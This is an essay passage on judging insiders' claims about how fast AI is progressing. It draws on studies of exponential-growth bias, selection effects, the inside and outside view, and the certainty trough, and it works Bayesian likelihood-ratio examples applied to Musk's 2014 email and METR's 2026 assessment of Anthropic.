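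People also overestimate how well they judge exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, gave 96 students 32 questions about growing investments, without calculators, and paid up to $25 for an accurate answer. On a scale where 0 means treating growth as linear and 1 means getting it right, the students averaged 0.65. Those who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer would have been worth at least $13.67 to them, but the average offer for it was $5.70. By this measure 86 per cent of the students were overconfident, and the least skilled tended to be the most overconfident. Students were also willing to pay $4.59 for a spreadsheet, though having one didn't significantly improve their answers.

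Working through exponential growth in steps can make people less likely to underestimate it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, questioned Americans in March 2020, when cases were doubling every three days. Asked about the past five days, people guessed too many cases for the first three and too few for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. In a later study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead, after five doublings, or a 32-fold rise. People who had to estimate in three-day steps gave final figures 173 per cent higher than people who estimated only the final number. An outsider who has METR's doubling time can therefore remove much of this bias by writing out the steps, without any inside knowledge.

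Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner tested for exponential growth bias in judgements about AI in two experiments with several hundred Americans. People underestimated AI's abilities, according to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024). They also rejected the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The article illustrates the bias with a penny doubled 64 times, which it values at "more than 184 billion dollars", about a millionth of the correct figure.

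Meikle assumes that AI has progressed exponentially, and a low forecast is an error only if it has. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most exponential processes run into a capacity limit, so logistic curves may describe them better in the long run. Someone who underestimates exponential growth will seem right about a curve that is levelling off. Exponential growth bias can explain why outsiders miss fast progress, but it isn't evidence that progress is fast.

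### What makes insiders too sure

People who believe AI progress is fast may be more likely to join an AI company, a selection effect that AI Impacts described. Even a moderate difference in how likely people are to join can greatly change the mix of views among staff. If 20 per cent of researchers would call progress fast whatever the evidence, and they are four times as likely as the rest to join, they will make up half the staff.

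Self-interest can change what people believe as well as what they admit. In a field experiment summarised in National Affairs' *thinking about issues*, Marco Islam and Christoph Drobner randomly gave some people a stronger incentive to visit a café during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those people went more often and rated the risk lower, and they lowered their ratings before the visit, without any new information. An incentive to visit a café is very different from stock options, but the result suggests that sincerity is a poor test of whether someone's interests have affected their judgement.

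Payment can affect professional assessors too. Knapp and Stelzeneder cite a 2012 finding that ratings tend to be higher when the issuer pays for them than when investors do, which is a good reason for METR to refuse fees. Readers also have to work out whether the source of each statement gains from reporting faster or slower progress, since a company near its own safety threshold, as Anthropic was, gains from reporting slower progress. Reputation has a similar effect, since a researcher who has spent ten years on a method would like it to matter.

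Insiders may also see only selected results. Suppose one system completes a task 20 per cent of the time and a better one 40 per cent. If staff make ten attempts and show a visitor only a success, they will have one to show in 89 per cent of sessions with the weaker system and 99 per cent with the stronger, so the visitor learns almost nothing about which system it is. A single attempt chosen in advance would be more informative, because the stronger system would succeed twice as often. An engineer who watched all ten attempts would know far more than the visitor, although both could truthfully say they had seen the system work.

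Insiders may also get their views from one another. The philosopher Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) that many people in AI and AI safety have "coalesced" around the view that AI will automate AI research within a few years, become far more capable than any human soon afterwards, and transform the world very quickly after that. If colleagues formed this view together, their agreement adds little to the evidence from any one of them. Williams nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans, because they have built a technology that works and their forecasting record on capabilities seems better than that of many critics.

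### Plans and track records

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes another source of overconfidence, which does not depend on money or enthusiasm. People tend to treat their own project as unique. They take what Kahneman and Lovallo call the *inside view*, predicting from the project's plan and the scenarios they can imagine, and neglect the *outside view*, which uses the statistics of similar projects. LessWrong's *inside outside view* gives an example. Someone who can do 20 per cent of a job each day expects to finish in five days. If all their earlier jobs ended just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days off, they should expect to take about 30.

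Kahneman had done this himself. He and several colleagues were writing a school textbook and expected to need about two years. One of them, Seymour Fox, recalled that comparable teams had either given up or taken at least seven years. The book took eight. Writing in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of that comparison "surely a fluke". He claims only that the outside view indicates roughly where the answer lies, if one has chosen the right set of cases. Where good records exist, the correction can be large. Collins reports in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate the demand for new railways by 51 per cent, so actual use is about two thirds of the forecast.

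An AI researcher is in the same position as the textbook writers. The researcher knows what the next experiment is, why it should work and what would follow if it did, but the plan leaves out problems nobody has met yet. Lovallo and Kahneman add that organisational pressures in business also encourage optimism, so managers exaggerate the benefits of the investments they propose. Musk's dates for self-driving Teslas look like a classic example of the textbook writers' mistake.

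For AI, however, the main difficulty is choosing the set of similar cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, examined the view that AI has repeatedly been overhyped and that people should therefore expect the same now. Someone who starts instead from the test scores that forecasters have underestimated since 2021 will adjust forecasts up rather than down. Both approaches are outside views. According to the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term, partly because people use it in so many senses.

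It is better to compare an insider's claim with the record of similar forecasts. If the claim is that AI will soon take over an occupation, the relevant cases are Hinton's prediction about radiologists and the predictions about robotaxis, which are grounds for expecting a later date than the insider gives. The forecasting contests are the relevant record for claims about next year's benchmark scores, and they give no reason to expect an insider's forecast to be too high.

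### The certainty trough

Closeness to a technology can also make people doubt it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that a technology's makers are less certain about it than the committed users and managers who rely on their results without having produced them. The makers know how the system can fail and how much judgement went into its test results. People further away are also uncertain, especially those who dislike the technology or back a rival. The "trough" is the dip in uncertainty among the users and managers in the middle.

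In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe describes the doubt that can come from working closely on a tool: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on climate models, so a person can doubt a tool's details and be confident in its main results.

But the people who build a system don't always see its faults best. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed modellers who build large climate simulations, and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. She also had trouble telling modellers from users, because many groups contribute parts of a simulation.

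The line between makers and users is even less clear at AI companies, since an engineer at Anthropic may both help build Claude and rely on it. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial were users, and they thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Musk had been an investor who depended on what DeepMind's researchers showed him, so he was nearer to the committed middle than to the makers. His alarm is consistent with that position, because someone who fears that a technology will become too powerful is sure that it will work.

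Researchers work on whatever the system can't yet do, and when it learns to do that, they move on to something harder. The share of failures in an ordinary week may therefore stay the same for years while the system improves enormously. Unless researchers go back to last year's tasks, they will learn little about the rate of progress from their daily work. This may be partly why AI researchers, too, underestimated the jump on the MATH benchmark.

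### A report as evidence

All these influences can be put into one calculation. What matters is how much more likely the report would be if progress were fast than if it were slow. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives

*odds after = odds before × P(report if fast) / P(report if slow)*

This fraction is called the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose "fast" means that the length of task AI can complete doubles at least once a year. To use invented numbers, an outsider might give this a probability of 30 per cent, or odds of 3:7, and then hear an insider call progress fast.

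| | Says "fast" if it is fast | Says "fast" if it is slow | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful insider | 90% | 15% | 6 | 72% |
| Enthusiastic insider | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Salesman | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |

All three are equally likely to be right when progress is fast. They differ only in how they behave when it is slow, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to observe. That behaviour also matters more than honesty, because the enthusiast may believe everything in the report.

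An insider's report is much weaker evidence if the outsider can't tell what kind of insider is speaking. Suppose half the laboratory's staff are optimists who would call progress fast regardless, and the other half are careful. An employee drawn at random then says "fast" 95 per cent of the time if progress is fast and 57.5 per cent of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.65, so the report raises the probability that progress is fast to only 41 per cent.

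A report that goes against the insider's interest deserves more weight. The enthusiast might call progress *slow* 10 per cent of the time when it is fast and 40 per cent of the time when it is slow. The likelihood ratio for that report is one quarter, so it lowers the outsider's probability that progress is fast from 30 per cent to 10. The same person's praise raised that probability by only nine points.

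How the report reached the outsider also matters. Imagine a company with 100 careful employees, each of whom would publicly announce a breakthrough with a probability of 30 per cent if progress were fast and 5 per cent if it were slow. An announcement from an employee chosen beforehand is therefore six times as likely if progress is fast. But if the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one of them announces a breakthrough is over 99 per cent in both cases. Reading a startling quotation from somebody at the company is then almost no evidence of fast progress, because newspapers and social media would have found one either way.

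### Ten people, one demonstration

Suppose ten enthusiastic insiders all call progress fast. If their reports were independent, each would multiply the outsider's odds by 1.5. Together, the ten reports would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the outsider's probability from 30 to 96 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten saw the same demonstration and know nothing else. If a demonstration that impressive would happen 90 per cent of the time if progress is fast and 60 per cent of the time if it is slow, its likelihood ratio is 1.5. Ten accounts can make the outsider sure that the demonstration took place, but they can't make it stronger evidence of fast progress than it was for the people who saw it. The outsider's probability of fast progress therefore can't rise above 39 per cent, however many people report the demonstration.

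Real groups fall between these extremes. Employees of one company share a chat system and internal results, and often eat lunch together, but a person who plans training runs sees different things from a person who tests finished models. METR's interviews at Anthropic were more informative than fifteen poll responses would have been, because the interviewers could ask what each view was based on. Reports from rival companies are better still, if the speakers aren't just repeating what they have read from each other.

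The same reasoning applies to charts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends comparing independent trend lines, such as compute, benchmark saturation and task length, and being more confident when they agree. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index are only partly independent, because both draw on tests of many of the same models, and those tests tend to use tasks that a computer can mark.

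Testimony is weakest on the *shape* of growth, because fast linear progress can look much like exponential progress. Something that starts at 100 and gains 50 a year reaches 200 after two years, while something that grows by 50 per cent a year reaches 225. In a field without a natural unit, even a perfectly honest insider with full access would be about equally impressed by either, so their report is about as likely under linear growth as under exponential growth (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Only a series of measurements can show which kind of growth took place.

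### Questions for any such claim

These considerations lead to six questions, which the table puts to Musk's email and to METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

| | Musk, 2014 | METR on Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantity? | Progress in "artificial general intelligence", undefined | A combined benchmark score |
| On what scale? | None given | Index points, an interval scale |
| Over what dates? | None given | Since October 2025, compared with the 19 months before |
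| Seen at first hand? | Partly, as an investor until early 2014 | Internal data and interviews, but Anthropic ran the tests of unreleased models |
| What to gain? | Little that is visible, though he was already worried about AI | No fee, but a need for future access |
| What could prove it wrong? | No serious danger within ten years, with no threshold for "serious" | Independent tests of the models once they are public |

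A claim that gives no quantity, scale or dates can still be honest and even correct, but nobody can check it. It therefore makes sense to ask the speaker for a number before arguing about motives. If the answer is, for example, that revenue has doubled each year since 2023, the motives hardly matter because the answer can be checked against the accounts.

Forecasts that can fail also gradually reveal how often a person says "soon" when the event is not near, which is the figure missing from the Bayesian calculation. One hit or miss reveals little, but over a dozen dated forecasts of the same kind, the careful insider and the enthusiast in the table above would begin to look different. The forecasts have to be of the same kind because accuracy about test scores may not carry over to cars or jobs.

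It also helps to separate claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed. Williams argues that the best objections to the expectations common in AI circles concern how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. Hinton later defended his forecast about radiologists by making the same distinction. An insider may have seen that a method works, and on which problems, but predicting a date also requires assumptions about money, rivals, customers and future problems, and access to a laboratory helps much less with those.
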